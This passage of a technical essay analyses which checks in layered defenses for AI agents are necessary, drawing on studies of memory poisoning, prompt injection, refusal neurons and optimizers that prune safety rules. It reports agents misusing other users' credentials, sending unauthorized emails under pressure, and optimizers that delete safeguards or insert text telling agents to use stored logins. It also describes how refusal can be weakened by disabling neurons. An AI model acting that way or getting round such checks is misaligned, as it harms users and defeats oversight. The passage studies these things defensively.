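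Without the rule that decides which claims the agent sees, SAFE-Mem had an attack success rate of 62.3% with GPT-4o-mini, higher than the 49.8% with no defense. The rest of SAFE-Mem improves the agent's memory, which also helps the agent find planted claims when no rule keeps them out.

A different attacker makes another check necessary. In a medical test where several users shared one memory, the attacker was one of the users, so the planted records carried a real user's authority. The scope check stopped every attempt to run code on the wrong patient's records, and without it 44.4% of attempts succeeded. The main benchmark stores everything in one user's memory and contains no attacks by a second user, so a search on that benchmark alone could discard the scope check, just as the search in the five-check example discards E.

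### When a proof can replace sampling

SAFE-Mem comes with a proof about claims from outside sources:

1. The system sets a sentence's authority from the channel through which it arrived. The attacker cannot change the record of that channel, so every sentence on a web page has description authority.
2. A claim based on several sentences takes the lowest authority among them.
3. Only a user's explicit request to remember something can raise that authority, and this claim has no such request.
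4. The effective level is the lower of the claim's kind and its authority, so it stays at description whatever kind the language model assigns.
5. If a request needs more than a description, the agent does not see the claim.

The argument does not depend on what the page says or how many copies the attacker plants, so the proof covers every possible page, including the worst case. No sample of pages could do this. Proofs about exact rules, such as those used to extract cores with a solver, have the same advantage.

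A proof can replace sampling when the attack class is defined by what the attacker controls and the check's decision depends only on things outside that control. The running code must also follow the check's rule, and the proved property must be the one the operator cares about. SAFE-Mem's proof assumes that the channel records are correct and that nobody persuades the user to save a malicious claim. Li, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a user who agrees to save one gives it the authority the attacker wanted. The proof also doesn't cover false statements that do not borrow anyone's authority.

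The proof also does not establish the attack success rate. It applies only when a language model decides that a request needs more than a description. These decisions matched human labels for 94.0% of requests with GPT-5.6-Terra and 85.3% with GPT-4o-mini. The original attacks succeeded 2.6% and 6.2% of the time, respectively. At a 5% threshold, SAFE-Mem is therefore sufficient with GPT-5.6-Terra but not with GPT-4o-mini, although the same proof applies to both. An operator still has to sample the steps that the proof does not cover.

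Checks in ordinary program code have done well in some adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker on nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a code filter on the model's answers leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter stops that kind of leak from that attacker, but it might not stop a harmful tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing fixed rules on agents' actions, and treats whether such rules can resist a strong adaptive attacker as an open question.

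### What a test set must contain

The attacks used to search for a core must work when every check is off. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. A search that used this attack and accepted success rates up to 5% would keep no checks, because the attack already falls below that limit without them.

The set also needs at least one working attack for every threat that a check was built to stop, including checks that the search may discard. The experimenter should run each attack with the overlapping checks off, to see whether the intended check blocks it. *JANUS* (2026), a system for defending web applications, records which rule blocked each attack first and which rules would block it if the earlier ones were disabled, and it marks inconclusive replays as unknown. If no attack exercises a check, the experimenter should report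 that check's value as unknown too.

A test set should include each kind of attack in several wordings and from more than one source. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, found that defenses effective on one benchmark often fail on others, and recommends varying the tasks, attack types and text lengths. By contrast, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares the security of its final combinations on five representative attacks. That may be enough to rank the combinations against those five, but it leaves much of a broad attack class untested.

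The test set must include some attacks that are new to everyone who designed or selected the defense. Fixing the test plan in advance doesn't guarantee this. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) set its plan before the runs, but acknowledges that its main tests reuse tasks the researchers had already explored. The set should also include harmless tasks, scored by whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

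Finally, the test needs an attacker who knows which checks the candidate core contains. Running one against every subset would cost too much, but the experimenter can alternate between searching and attacking:

1. Find a core on the current sample.
2. Let the attacker try to defeat that core within a stated budget of attempts.
3. If an attack succeeds reliably, add it to the sample and search again.

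In the five-check example, the first search may return {A}. The attacker then finds attack 4, which only E blocks, so every later core must contain E, and the next search can return {A, E}. Each round rules out at least one subset, so the process must end. It ends either with an attack that defeats the full defense, in which case no worst-case core exists, or with a core that the attacker could not defeat within the budget. The experimenter should then give a fresh attacker the same budget against both that core and the full defense, because the earlier attacks helped choose the core.

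## Is a check outside the core unnecessary?

A developer whose core has held against a determined attacker may conclude that the remaining checks are unnecessary. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The subset K is sufficient.
2. K is minimal.
3. Therefore, the checks outside K are unnecessary.

This conclusion does not depend on K being minimal, because minimality describes only the checks in K. The same conclusion would follow from a sufficient set that contained superfluous checks.

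For the attacks, model, threshold and outcome that the experimenter tested, K's sufficiency shows that the defense can do without the other checks while K works. In that limited sense, a check outside K is unnecessary, because a necessary check would be in every sufficient subset.

A check can be unnecessary without being useless. The five-check defense has two cores, {A} and {B, C, D}. B, C, D and E are unnecessary because {A} is sufficient without them, and A and E are unnecessary because {B, C, D} is sufficient without them. Each check is therefore unnecessary, but a defense with no checks lets every attack through.

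### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant checks

A check is relevant if it belongs to at least one core and irrelevant if it belongs to none. For each check, the last column of this table shows how many of the 16 subsets of the other four checks become sufficient when that check is added.

| Check | Core that contains it | Status | Subsets it makes sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | relevant, not necessary | 14 of 16 |
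| B, C or D | {B, C, D} | relevant, not necessary | 2 of 16 each |
| E | none | irrelevant | 0 of 16 |

No check in this defense is necessary, and only E is irrelevant. Leave-one-out ablation gives all five checks a score of zero, although A makes a difference in seven times as many subsets as B does.

A check is necessary exactly when it belongs to every core. If some core lacks the check, that core is sufficient without it, so the check is not necessary. Conversely, if the check is not necessary, some sufficient subset lacks it, and shrinking that subset gives a core that also lacks it.

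In a monotone defense, adding a check E that belongs to no core never makes an insufficient subset sufficient. Suppose it did for some insufficient subset T. The enlarged subset would contain a core, and since no core includes E, that core would lie entirely inside T. T would then already be sufficient, which contradicts the assumption.

Without monotonicity, a check that belongs to no core can still help block an attack. In the earlier defense, where filter P holds suspicious inputs and reviewers Q and R can release them, {P} is the only core, so R is outside it. But if all three checks are on and a developer removes only R, the attack that Q wrongly clears gets through.

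The evidence that each kind of claim requires also differs. For a monotone defense whose full set is sufficient:

| Claim about a check | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| It is necessary | The full set fails without it |
| It is not necessary | One sufficient subset lacks it |
| It is relevant | One insufficient subset becomes sufficient when it is added |
| It is irrelevant | A complete list of the cores, none of which contains it |

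Finding one core proves only that the checks outside it are not necessary. If a deletion search ends at {A}, we still don't know whether B is a useful backup or, like E, does nothing. Finding out for every check requires the longer search for all the cores.

Social scientists who compare cases face the same problem. *The Logical Minimization* looks for combinations of five conditions that account for the survival of democracies. When the analysis accepts less consistent combinations and makes assumptions about those that never occurred, the data support five equally short explanations. Two of these share literacy and stability, but one adds development and leaves out industrialization, while the other does the reverse. A reader who saw only one explanation could wrongly conclude that the condition it leaves out plays no part.

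### Mackie's account of causes

Philosophers have discussed this kind of partial necessity in causes. Mackie (1965) argues in *Causes and Conditions* that a cause need not be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was a needed part of a set of conditions, including flammable material nearby, that together were enough to cause the fire. It was not sufficient by itself, and it was not necessary, because something else could have started a fire.

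Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Check B is one because it cannot block all three attacks alone, but {B, C, D} can, and that set would fail without B. The set is unnecessary because A alone also blocks all three. Since A is sufficient alone, it is not strictly an INUS condition, but it falls under Mackie's wider phrase "at least an INUS condition". E is neither.

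The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* notes that a scheme like Mackie's became the foundation for the "sufficient cause model", which epidemiologists use for diseases that any of several sets of factors can produce.

Overdetermination occurs when two sufficient causes are present at once. If attack 1 reaches both A and B, either one would block it. Mackie calls a factor the cause on a particular occasion only if no other sufficient set lacking that factor was present. By this rule, neither A nor B caused the block. Leave-one-out ablation gives the same answer, because removing either check alone changes nothing. Mackie's rule and ablation both test whether the outcome on that occasion depended on the check. Core membership depends instead on what the check can do in some combination, including combinations that nobody is running.

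A related case is preemption, in which one cause acts before another can have any effect. For example, if A runs first and blocks the attack, the log records no blocks by B, C or D. *Mackie Remixed* (2007) argues that Mackie's account handles such cases best, but proposes a dramatic revision to solve its other problems.

### Three protections in a small firm

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes overlapping protections for an agent that has to email quarterly updates to clients of a simulated Hong Kong asset manager. Only 14 of the firm's 415 contact records belong to people the agent may contact, who must be existing clients, count as professional investors, and have agreed to marketing. A manager then sends six messages that press for a larger number without giving permission to break any rule.

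Three protections can prevent unauthorized emails:

- *Purpose* states the task and its limits in every turn.
- *Permission* makes the search tool refuse queries outside those limits.
- *Persistence* checks each action just before it happens.

A fourth control, *Proof*, only keeps a log. Voroshilov ran each configuration 15 times with the model deepseek-chat and a prompt that didn't otherwise state the limits. The log was on in every row except the first.

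| Protections on | Runs with a search that was too wide | Emails refused per run | Runs with unauthorized emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | – | 13 |
| Purpose, Permission, Persistence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose, Persistence | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 15 | 2–12 | 0 |

Voroshilov concludes that each protection is sufficient on its own and works by a different mechanism. Permission keeps the agent from finding the wrong people, Purpose keeps it from writing to those it finds, and Persistence stops the emails it tries to send. If this is right, there are three cores of one check each, so no single protection is necessary and all three are relevant.

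The experiment supports some parts of this conclusion better than others. Persistence prevented every unauthorized email when only the log ran with it. Purpose never ran without Persistence, but Persistence refused nothing in those 15 runs. If Persistence acts only by refusing emails, the runs would have ended the same way without it. Permission never ran without Purpose, which changes what the agent tries to do, so the claim about Permission rests on how Permission works rather than on a test.

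Another result casts doubt on Purpose. When the system prompt stated the limits once and the agent had no other protection, it sent unauthorized emails in 4 of 15 runs with the same six messages. (The abstract gives 2 of 15, which comes from a version with three messages.) Repeating the limits in every turn may explain the drop from four to zero, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could also be chance. Fifteen clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

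Protections that are each sufficient to block an attack can still differ in how they affect the agent's work. Runs that relied on Persistence took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 for the complete framework, because the agent kept trying to send emails and being refused. Two of the Persistence runs reached no recipients. A developer who kept Persistence as the smallest core would prevent the unauthorized emails but make the agent slower and less reliable.

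The core also depends on what counts as a failure. If failure includes searching for people the agent is not allowed to contact, Persistence alone fails in every run, and Persistence and Purpose together fail in 11 of 15. Permission is then necessary if the defense is monotone. This matters legally because Voroshilov does not settle whether such a search already counts as using personal data. The log prevented no emails, but it is the only control that would let the firm show a regulator what the agent had done.

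Scoring errors can have the same effect as a change of outcome. Voroshilov's analysis at first counted refused emails as sent, which inverted the ablation result. Voroshilov developed the framework, tested it on only one model in one simulated firm, and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. Voroshilov also added Purpose to the framework after seeing that stated limits reduced breaches, so that result is not independent confirmation.

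### A theorem that four layers are all necessary

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, argues for the opposite conclusion, that a defense has no spare parts. The system has four layers:

- Layer 0 makes a decision and its effect one indivisible step, so nothing can change between the check and the action.
- Layer 1 enforces rules on each request, using the agent's history.
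- Layer 2 looks for gradual changes in behavior across many requests.
- Layer 3 divides access fairly among the people who control the agents.

The theorem states that no smaller combination of these layers can guarantee four properties at once. The properties are indivisible decisions, detection of changed behavior, fair shares, and protection against someone who registers many agents to gain a larger share. Fernandez also tested eight of the 16 possible combinations in simulation, with 20 trials each. The table shows how many trials satisfied each property.

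| Layers on | Indivisible decisions | Changes detected | Fair shares | No gain from extra agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Without layer 0 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Without layer 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Without layer 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Without layer 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 |

Removing layer 1, 2 or 3 made at least one property fail in every trial. Removing layer 0 caused one failure in 20 trials, which just meets a 5% threshold, although the true rate could be as high as 22%. The paper counts this result as a failure in the table's caption but says in the text that the three remaining layers passed all four guarantees.

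Fernandez calls the result a "runtime equivalence observation" rather than a counterexample, because layer 1 makes the same decisions on well-formed requests with or without layer 0. But the theorem concerns an attacker who exploits the gap between a check and the action it approves.

This answer is sound in principle, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case and ordinary trials may never include it. But it means the trials provide almost no evidence that layer 0 is necessary, so that part of the claim rests on the proof alone. The explanation also conflicts with two other results. If layer 1 covers what layer 0 does, then layer 1 with only layer 2, or with only layer 3, should also make indivisible decisions, but neither pair did in any of the 20 trials.

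The proof is narrower than the paper's summary implies. It covers only combinations of these four layers, so it cannot rule out a different design with fewer parts. Some of the properties are also defined in terms of the mechanism that is supposed to provide them. For example, the definition of indivisible decisions requires layer 0's own decision function, which makes layer 0 necessary almost by definition, even if another mechanism would prevent the same attacks.

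The table also shows that adding a requirement can make another layer necessary. An operator who cares only about fair shares and extra agents could use just layers 1 and 3, which satisfied both properties in every trial.

### Refusal wording and harmful answers

The effect of the chosen outcome is even clearer inside a language model. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons behind a model's refusals. In Qwen3-4B, an open model, they identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons in one type of layer (about 0.014%), then disabled them and measured the effect in several ways.

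| Outcome measured | Prompts | Result with the 50 neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Model's preference for opening with a refusal | 200 harmful requests | fell by 57% |
| Format of the answer | 520 harmful requests | changed for 80% |
| Compliance in a short answer | 14 requests the model had refused | 12 counted as compliance |
| Harmful compliance | 520 harmful requests | 3 answers, all with disclaimers |

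These neurons matter a great deal for producing the usual refusal wording but are hardly needed for withholding harmful content. In 296 of the 520 cases, the model replaced the standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which kind of refusal the model gives, not whether it refuses.

The two compliance figures, 12 of 14 and 3 of 520, seem to contradict each other. The higher rate comes from the prompts Liu and colleagues used to find the neurons, with answers cut off after 60 tokens. An answer that drops the standard refusal and begins to discuss the subject might look like compliance at that length. A developer would judge the neurons either essential to safety or almost irrelevant to it, depending on which test they used.

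All three researchers work at Palo Alto Networks, whose threat research group, Unit 42, draws a more alarming lesson from the study. Its summary describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable, and recommends external filters, including the company's own product. The summary gives the 80% figure but doesn't mention that only three answers were harmful. External filters may well be worthwhile, but the small number of harmful answers is evidence that other parts of this model still provide protection.

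Which neurons matter most also depends on the type of request. For prompts about suicide, only 66% of the 50 most important neurons were also in the general set. Disabling the general set improved 7 of 17 answers to these prompts from unclear to a refusal. The neurons are not a monotone defense, because removing them can make the model refuse more often.

Results differed in other models. In this comparison, disabling the top 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusal by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller Qwen model, disabling 20 neurons stopped it from giving in to a user's false claims over several turns but made it worse at correcting false claims in a single turn.

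### Cores inside neural networks

Researchers have also searched neural networks for circuits, which are sets of connections that can perform most of a particular task while the researcher replaces the signals on all the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence. Only the words varied, from rare to common. Like one-pass deletion, the search removed a connection if doing so barely changed the model's output.

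The search found different circuits for different kinds of words, and these circuits overlapped less in larger models. In the smallest model, 65.5% of the connections selected for at least one kind of word were selected for every kind, compared with 15.4% in the largest.

Repeated searches with the same kind of word also found different circuits, so the differences between circuits for rare and common words may not mean that the models handle those words differently. In the largest model, two circuits found with the same kind of word shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, only slightly more than the 36.6% for circuits found with different kinds. Connections that the search had selected for only one kind of word gave the other kinds 81% to 97% of the benefit they gave that one. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

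The connections common to every condition did not form a working circuit on their own either. They recovered 13.7% to 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. In the four larger models, a broader set shared by most conditions recovered at least 99%. Similarly, the checks that belong to every core of a defense may not be sufficient together, and the five-check defense has no such checks.

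Papers on circuits also use "necessary" in another sense. Bayat Makou and colleagues call a circuit necessary because removing all of it left the model with at most 0.44% accuracy. The circuit is therefore a cut set, but its individual connections may not be necessary. In the same way, {A, B} is a cut set although neither A nor B is necessary.

The definition of "off" also had a large effect here. A looser test kept all of a component's outgoing connections active if the circuit included at least one of them. This raised the measured accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could look sufficient only because connections outside it were still active.

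The size of a core does not show how much redundancy surrounds it. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained small models to add numbers modulo 53. After the models had learned the task, further training left the number of internal dimensions sufficient for the task roughly constant, but the number Schiffman had to remove to break performance grew substantially. In another task, three separately trained models performed the same computation in almost unrelated sets of internal directions. A core from one model may therefore have no direct counterpart in another, even when both behave the same way.

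These findings concern tasks inside networks, not attacks on layered defenses, but they show that a careful search can return one of many interchangeable answers without any sign that the others exist.

### The form of a minimality claim

A claim that some checks form a core should state everything it depends on. The results for Persistence in Voroshilov's experiment can serve as an example:

| Part of the claim | Example |
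|---|---|
| Subset | Persistence, with the log also on |
| Attack class | Pressure from a manager to contact more people, tested with six fixed messages and one set of records |
| Model | deepseek-chat |
| Threshold | Unauthorized emails in at most 20% of runs |
| Meaning of "off" | The prompt doesn't state the limits, and the search tool accepts any query |
| Outcome | An email to someone outside the permitted group, not a search for such a person |
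| Uncertainty | No failures in 15 runs with Persistence, so a rate of up to 18%; 13 failures in 15 without it, so a rate of at least 64% |

The 20% threshold is only for illustration, because 15 runs are too few to support a much stricter one. The last row needs both figures because the first supports sufficiency and the second supports minimality.

The claim should then include what the experiment showed about each check outside the core. Purpose also appeared sufficient in 15 runs, so it is probably relevant. Nobody tested Permission without Purpose, so we don't know whether Permission is sufficient alone. The log did not affect the emails, but the firm would still need it as evidence of what the agent did.

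## What happens when the checks outside the core are deleted?

As long as a core works, deleting the other checks has almost no effect that an ordinary test can measure. In a study of self-improving agents, So and colleagues examined what happens when such deletions are repeated. In these systems, a program rewrites the instructions around a fixed language model, and a rule called an acceptance gate keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a batch of tasks.

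The experiments used two simulated environments. AppWorld is the test described earlier, in which the rules AUTH, VERIFY, PROFILE and CAUTION guard against using another person's login credentials. In OpsSim, the agent clears out old cache and lock entries, and the notes contain a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Its four rules require the agent to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting anything (CONFIRM), avoid administrator rights, and try wildcard deletions in a dry run first. Neither environment has an attacker. The unsafe suggestion is already in the notes, and ordinary code checks whether the agent followed it.

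So and colleagues measured the harm rate for all 16 subsets of the rules in each environment, then ran 411 improvement loops. In 393 of these, the proposal in each round was to delete one randomly chosen rule, and the gate compared the agent's results with and without it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. A typical loop had eight rounds of 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

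### Why a gate cannot see the loss

Let T be the current set of rules, s the rule to delete, and h(T) the harm rate with T. The new harm, h₀₁, is the chance that the agent causes harm without s on a task where it causes none with s. A deletion is masked if the rules are sufficient both before and after it, and exposing if they are sufficient only before. For a masked deletion,

h₀₁ ≤ h(T without s) ≤ τ,

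because new harm is only a part of all the harm that occurs after the deletion. With a threshold τ of 5%, four trap tasks have at most a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of revealing any new harm.

The harm was even harder to notice at the measured rates. In AppWorld with the DeepSeek model, deletions added new harm in 1.6% of runs when they left a sufficient set and 42.2% when they left an insufficient one. At those rates, four trap tasks would reveal new harm about 6% and 89% of the time, respectively. A gate that rejected any new harm in its batch detected some after 2 of the 29 deletions that left a sufficient set and 14 of the 18 that left an insufficient one.

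A masked deletion can still reduce the margin, the fewest deletions that lead to an insufficient set:

m(T) = min |T \ T′|, over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > τ.

Here |T \ T′| is the number of rules in T but not in T′. A gate runs the agent with T, but the margin depends on smaller subsets that the gate never tests.

In one loop, for example, the gate accepted a change only if it raised the score and caused no new harm on the trap tasks. It accepted the deletion of PROFILE, AUTH and CAUTION in the first three rounds, then rejected five proposals to delete VERIFY. The harm rates below come from a separate set of tasks, with 40 runs per entry.

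| Rules left | Margin with DeepSeek | Harm with DeepSeek | Harm with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AUTH, VERIFY, CAUTION | 2 | 0 | 0.025 |
| VERIFY, CAUTION | 1 | 0 | 0.350 |
| VERIFY | 1 | 0.025 | 0.575 |

With DeepSeek, the final instructions caused harm in one run out of 40. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, the same instructions caused harm in 23.

The deleted rules barely lowered agents' scores in AppWorld, so removing them had little real benefit. Chance explains much of why they were still deleted, because an agent's results vary between runs. A gate that accepted any higher score approved 48% of the proposed deletions. For comparison, So and colleagues estimate that it would have approved 36% of edits that changed nothing. Five of its six loops ended with an insufficient set, four of them with no rules at all. A gate that required a significant improvement on McNemar's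 test approved 4% of deletions, and the rule set did not become insufficient in any of its six loops.

### Why the core changed with the model

With DeepSeek, the two cores were {AUTH} and {VERIFY}, so neither rule was necessary. With Qwen3-30B, the only sufficient sets in the 30-run measurements were the full set and the three sets that combine AUTH with two other rules. AUTH was therefore necessary, and the full set's margin fell from 2 to 1 even though no rule was deleted. VERIFY alone gave a 60% harm rate, the same as no rules.

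These cores are uncertain because each subset had few runs. In the separate 40-run test, AUTH with either VERIFY or CAUTION also met the 5% threshold, so two rules may be enough. AUTH alone was still insufficient, with harm in 22.5% of runs.

Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when AUTH and at least one other rule remained, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH. The pattern was the same in runs that ended before the step limit. The remaining rules should have made little difference if the model was just trying every credential it could find, which seemed possible because it completed only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and often ran out of steps.

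So and colleagues do not establish why this model relied on AUTH. One possible reason is that AUTH puts the owner's name in the note, while VERIFY requires the agent to look up its own credentials and compare them, which a weak model may fail to do.

Capable models misused credentials much less often. With VERIFY as the only rule, GPT-6 Luna did so in 5% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. The large effects all came from models that could hardly do the work, and few operators would choose those models for it. The experiment is better evidence that a core can change with the model than that a typical model update will cause harm.

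The same problem can arise even when no rule disappears. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, a published program that improves prompts automatically, three times. It left the credential rules word for word as they were, but twice it rewrote the note template so that each note told the agent to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still caused no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 under the original instructions. Both versions would have passed an audit that only checked whether the four rules were still present.

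### Why larger batches deleted cheaper rules

A significance test protects against deletions that look good by luck. But some rules do reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and deleting them is a real improvement by the gate's measure. In OpsSim, So and colleagues controlled the size of this reduction by having the owner whom CONFIRM consults stay silent on some tasks, which the agent then could not finish. With DeepSeek, CONFIRM was the only rule that was sufficient on its own.

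The table shows how many of six loops ended with an insufficient set when the gate required a significant improvement in task success. A dash means nobody ran that combination.

| Tasks lost with all four rules on | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – |
| 3% | – | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | – |
| 32% | – | 4 | – |

McNemar's test explains most of this. If every disagreement favors the shorter instructions, the gate requires at least five tasks that only they solve. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that all five disagreements favor them is 1/2⁵, or 3.1%, compared with 6.25% for four. If 15% of tasks are solved only with the shorter instructions, a 20-task batch contains about three such tasks and a 40-task batch about six. If the share is 3%, a 40-task batch contains about one and a 120-task batch about four, sometimes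 five or more. Each loop also gives the gate several chances to reach the threshold.

More generally, let g be the average gain in task success from a deletion, n the batch size, and σ the standard deviation of the difference on one task. The strength of the evidence is

z = g√n / σ,

and the gate accepts with a probability of roughly Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Quadrupling the batch doubles z, so a gain half as large can pass.

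So and colleagues used a simulation to predict that the gates would start to fail at a cost of 20% for 20 tasks, 9% for 40 and 3% for 120. The results broadly match these predictions. The drop from six loops to four at the highest cost is probably chance, because the gate accepted the deletion all four times a loop proposed removing CONFIRM when it was the last effective rule. The 120-task batches contained repeats, so they support the direction of the effect better than the exact costs.

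Adding more trap tasks does not solve the problem either. In another OpsSim experiment, half of the tasks contained traps and the gate rejected any change that caused new harm. None of the six loops became insufficient, but the gate accepted all 17 masked deletions, and no new harm appeared in any of those batches.

### What the remedies cost

So and colleagues tested two ways to preserve the backups. The first freezes safety text so the optimizer cannot change it. The second accepts an edit only if the new instructions would remain sufficient after any one more rule is removed. They compared the two in a version of OpsSim where the agent has only three steps, so the four rules together reduce task success from 100% to 27%.

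| Gate | Loops that became insufficient | Harm at the end | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 5 of 6 | 29% | 100% |
| Significant improvement | 4 of 6 | 13% | 100% |
| Any higher score, with CONFIRM frozen | 0 of 6 | 0% | 95% |
| Any higher score, with the single-removal test | 0 of 6 | 0% | 65% |

Freezing CONFIRM lowered task success by about 5 points, compared with 35 for the single-removal test. The drop was smaller because the optimizer could delete the rules around CONFIRM that reduced task success, while the single-removal test kept three rules to preserve a backup.

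Freezing also requires knowing which text matters. In four AppWorld loops, So and colleagues froze all the safety text and let a model rewrite the rest. With the final instructions, task completion rose from 40% to 72.5%, and 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B caused harm. But in one version, the model added a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks.

The single-removal test needs a list of rules and many more runs, but nobody has to choose an essential rule in advance. In AppWorld, it used 30 trap tasks for each removal, for a total of 1,228 runs over six loops. The rules remained sufficient in every loop, and the agent completed 37% of ordinary tasks. Harm with Qwen3-30B was 4%, compared with 21% for a gate that used a similar number of runs to test the new instructions as a whole.

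If the harm rates were exact, the single-removal test would preserve a margin of 2 when whole rules are deleted. But with 30 runs and one harmful run allowed, a subset with a true harm rate of 10% passes 18% of the time, and four of the six final sets had a margin of only 1. The test also missed changes in wording, and did not catch the weakening of VERIFY in any of the three loops where a model rewrote the text freely.

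In AppWorld, the plain significance test did better than either of these gates without any harm runs. Its final instructions caused harm in only 0.4% of runs with Qwen3-30B. But it also blocks progress, and would accept a real 7.5-point improvement in task success only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the gate that accepts any higher score.

These results all come from one October 2026 preprint, which covered two environments, one kind of harm in each, and four written rules. Most loops proposed deletions by design, so the results don't estimate how often real optimizers remove safeguards. Before the relevant runs, So and colleagues registered 177 predictions. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part, and six could not be scored. Of the 14 predictions behind the main claims, seven held. Three went in the predicted direction but fell short, two effects were stronger than predicted,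 and two gates that test for harm protected less well than predicted.

### The same problem in ships and power plants

In safety engineering, defense in depth means having several protections against the same accident, so that one can fail without disaster. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how breaching one of these redundant defenses has no visible effect, so nobody corrects it. Under constant pressure to save money, the defenses tend to degrade until an ordinary variation in someone's work causes an accident.

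His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Managers responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each made decisions that suited their own work, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. An acceptance gate is much simpler, because every decision follows a single rule and is recorded. But it creates the same pressure, because it rewards task success but not keeping a backup that hasn't been needed yet.

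Redundancy also protects less than it seems to when one cause can disable several defenses at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute define common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes a reliability model does not list as separate events. The NRC concludes from experience at nuclear plants that these failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable.

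*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that simple calculations assume failures are independent, and that common causes break this assumption. Suppose each of two checks is broken 2% of the time. If they fail independently, both are broken 0.04% of the time. If a tenth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, both are broken about 0.23% of the time, nearly six times as often. Adding a third check of the same kind lowers the chance that every check is broken only to about 0.20%, because the shared cause disables all three.

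Changing the model can make all the written rules fail together, since they all depend on the model to follow them. With Qwen3-8B, even the full set of four rules in AppWorld failed, with harm in 20% of runs. A spare check in ordinary code, such as a program that blocks any login with another user's credentials, would not depend on the model, but it could still share other weaknesses with the rules, such as a wrong record of who owns an account.

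### Standards that require a spare

Some industries must have backups by law. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US regulation for large aircraft, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. For a layered defense, the second condition means a margin of at least 2, which no core has by itself.

The FAA also limits latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur. Manufacturers must eliminate the significant ones where practical, or shorten the time they remain hidden, unless the system would meet the main safety requirements even with the failure present. A masked deletion is similar because the agent keeps working normally, but one more failure could now cause harm.

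The rule allows a design in which two failures together could cause a catastrophe, even if one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, but only under three conditions. The manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical. The catastrophe must remain unlikely after one hidden failure has occurred. The hidden failures that could combine with any one later failure must have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

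Similarly, US design criteria for nuclear plants (*10 CFR 50 App A*) require on-site electric power to be independent, redundant and testable enough to do its job despite a single failure. The criteria count several failures with one cause as a single failure. If developers of agents adopted the same rule, four instructions that all fail because of one model update would count as one failure, even if the safety margin had looked large before.

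These standards fit AI agents imperfectly. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor breaks, but an attacker may look for the input that disables a check. A requirement to survive any single failure still makes sense against an attacker because it doesn't depend on a failure rate, but a limit such as 1 in 1,000 is much harder to justify.

### The case for pruning

The three-step version of OpsSim is also a strong argument against keeping every check. With all four rules in place, the agent would fail most of its tasks, and users might switch it off or find a way around it.

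Other checks reduce task success less but add delays, false alarms and maintenance work. In a defense that isn't monotone, removing a check can even make the system safer.

Rasmussen gives a more general reason to prefer a smaller defense. People adapt to a wider safety margin by working closer to its edge, so the extra margin may disappear in ways nobody planned. He suggests that operating close to a visible boundary may be safer than requiring large margins that are likely to erode. For an agent, a short list of checks that developers understand and test often could be better than a long one they have stopped examining.

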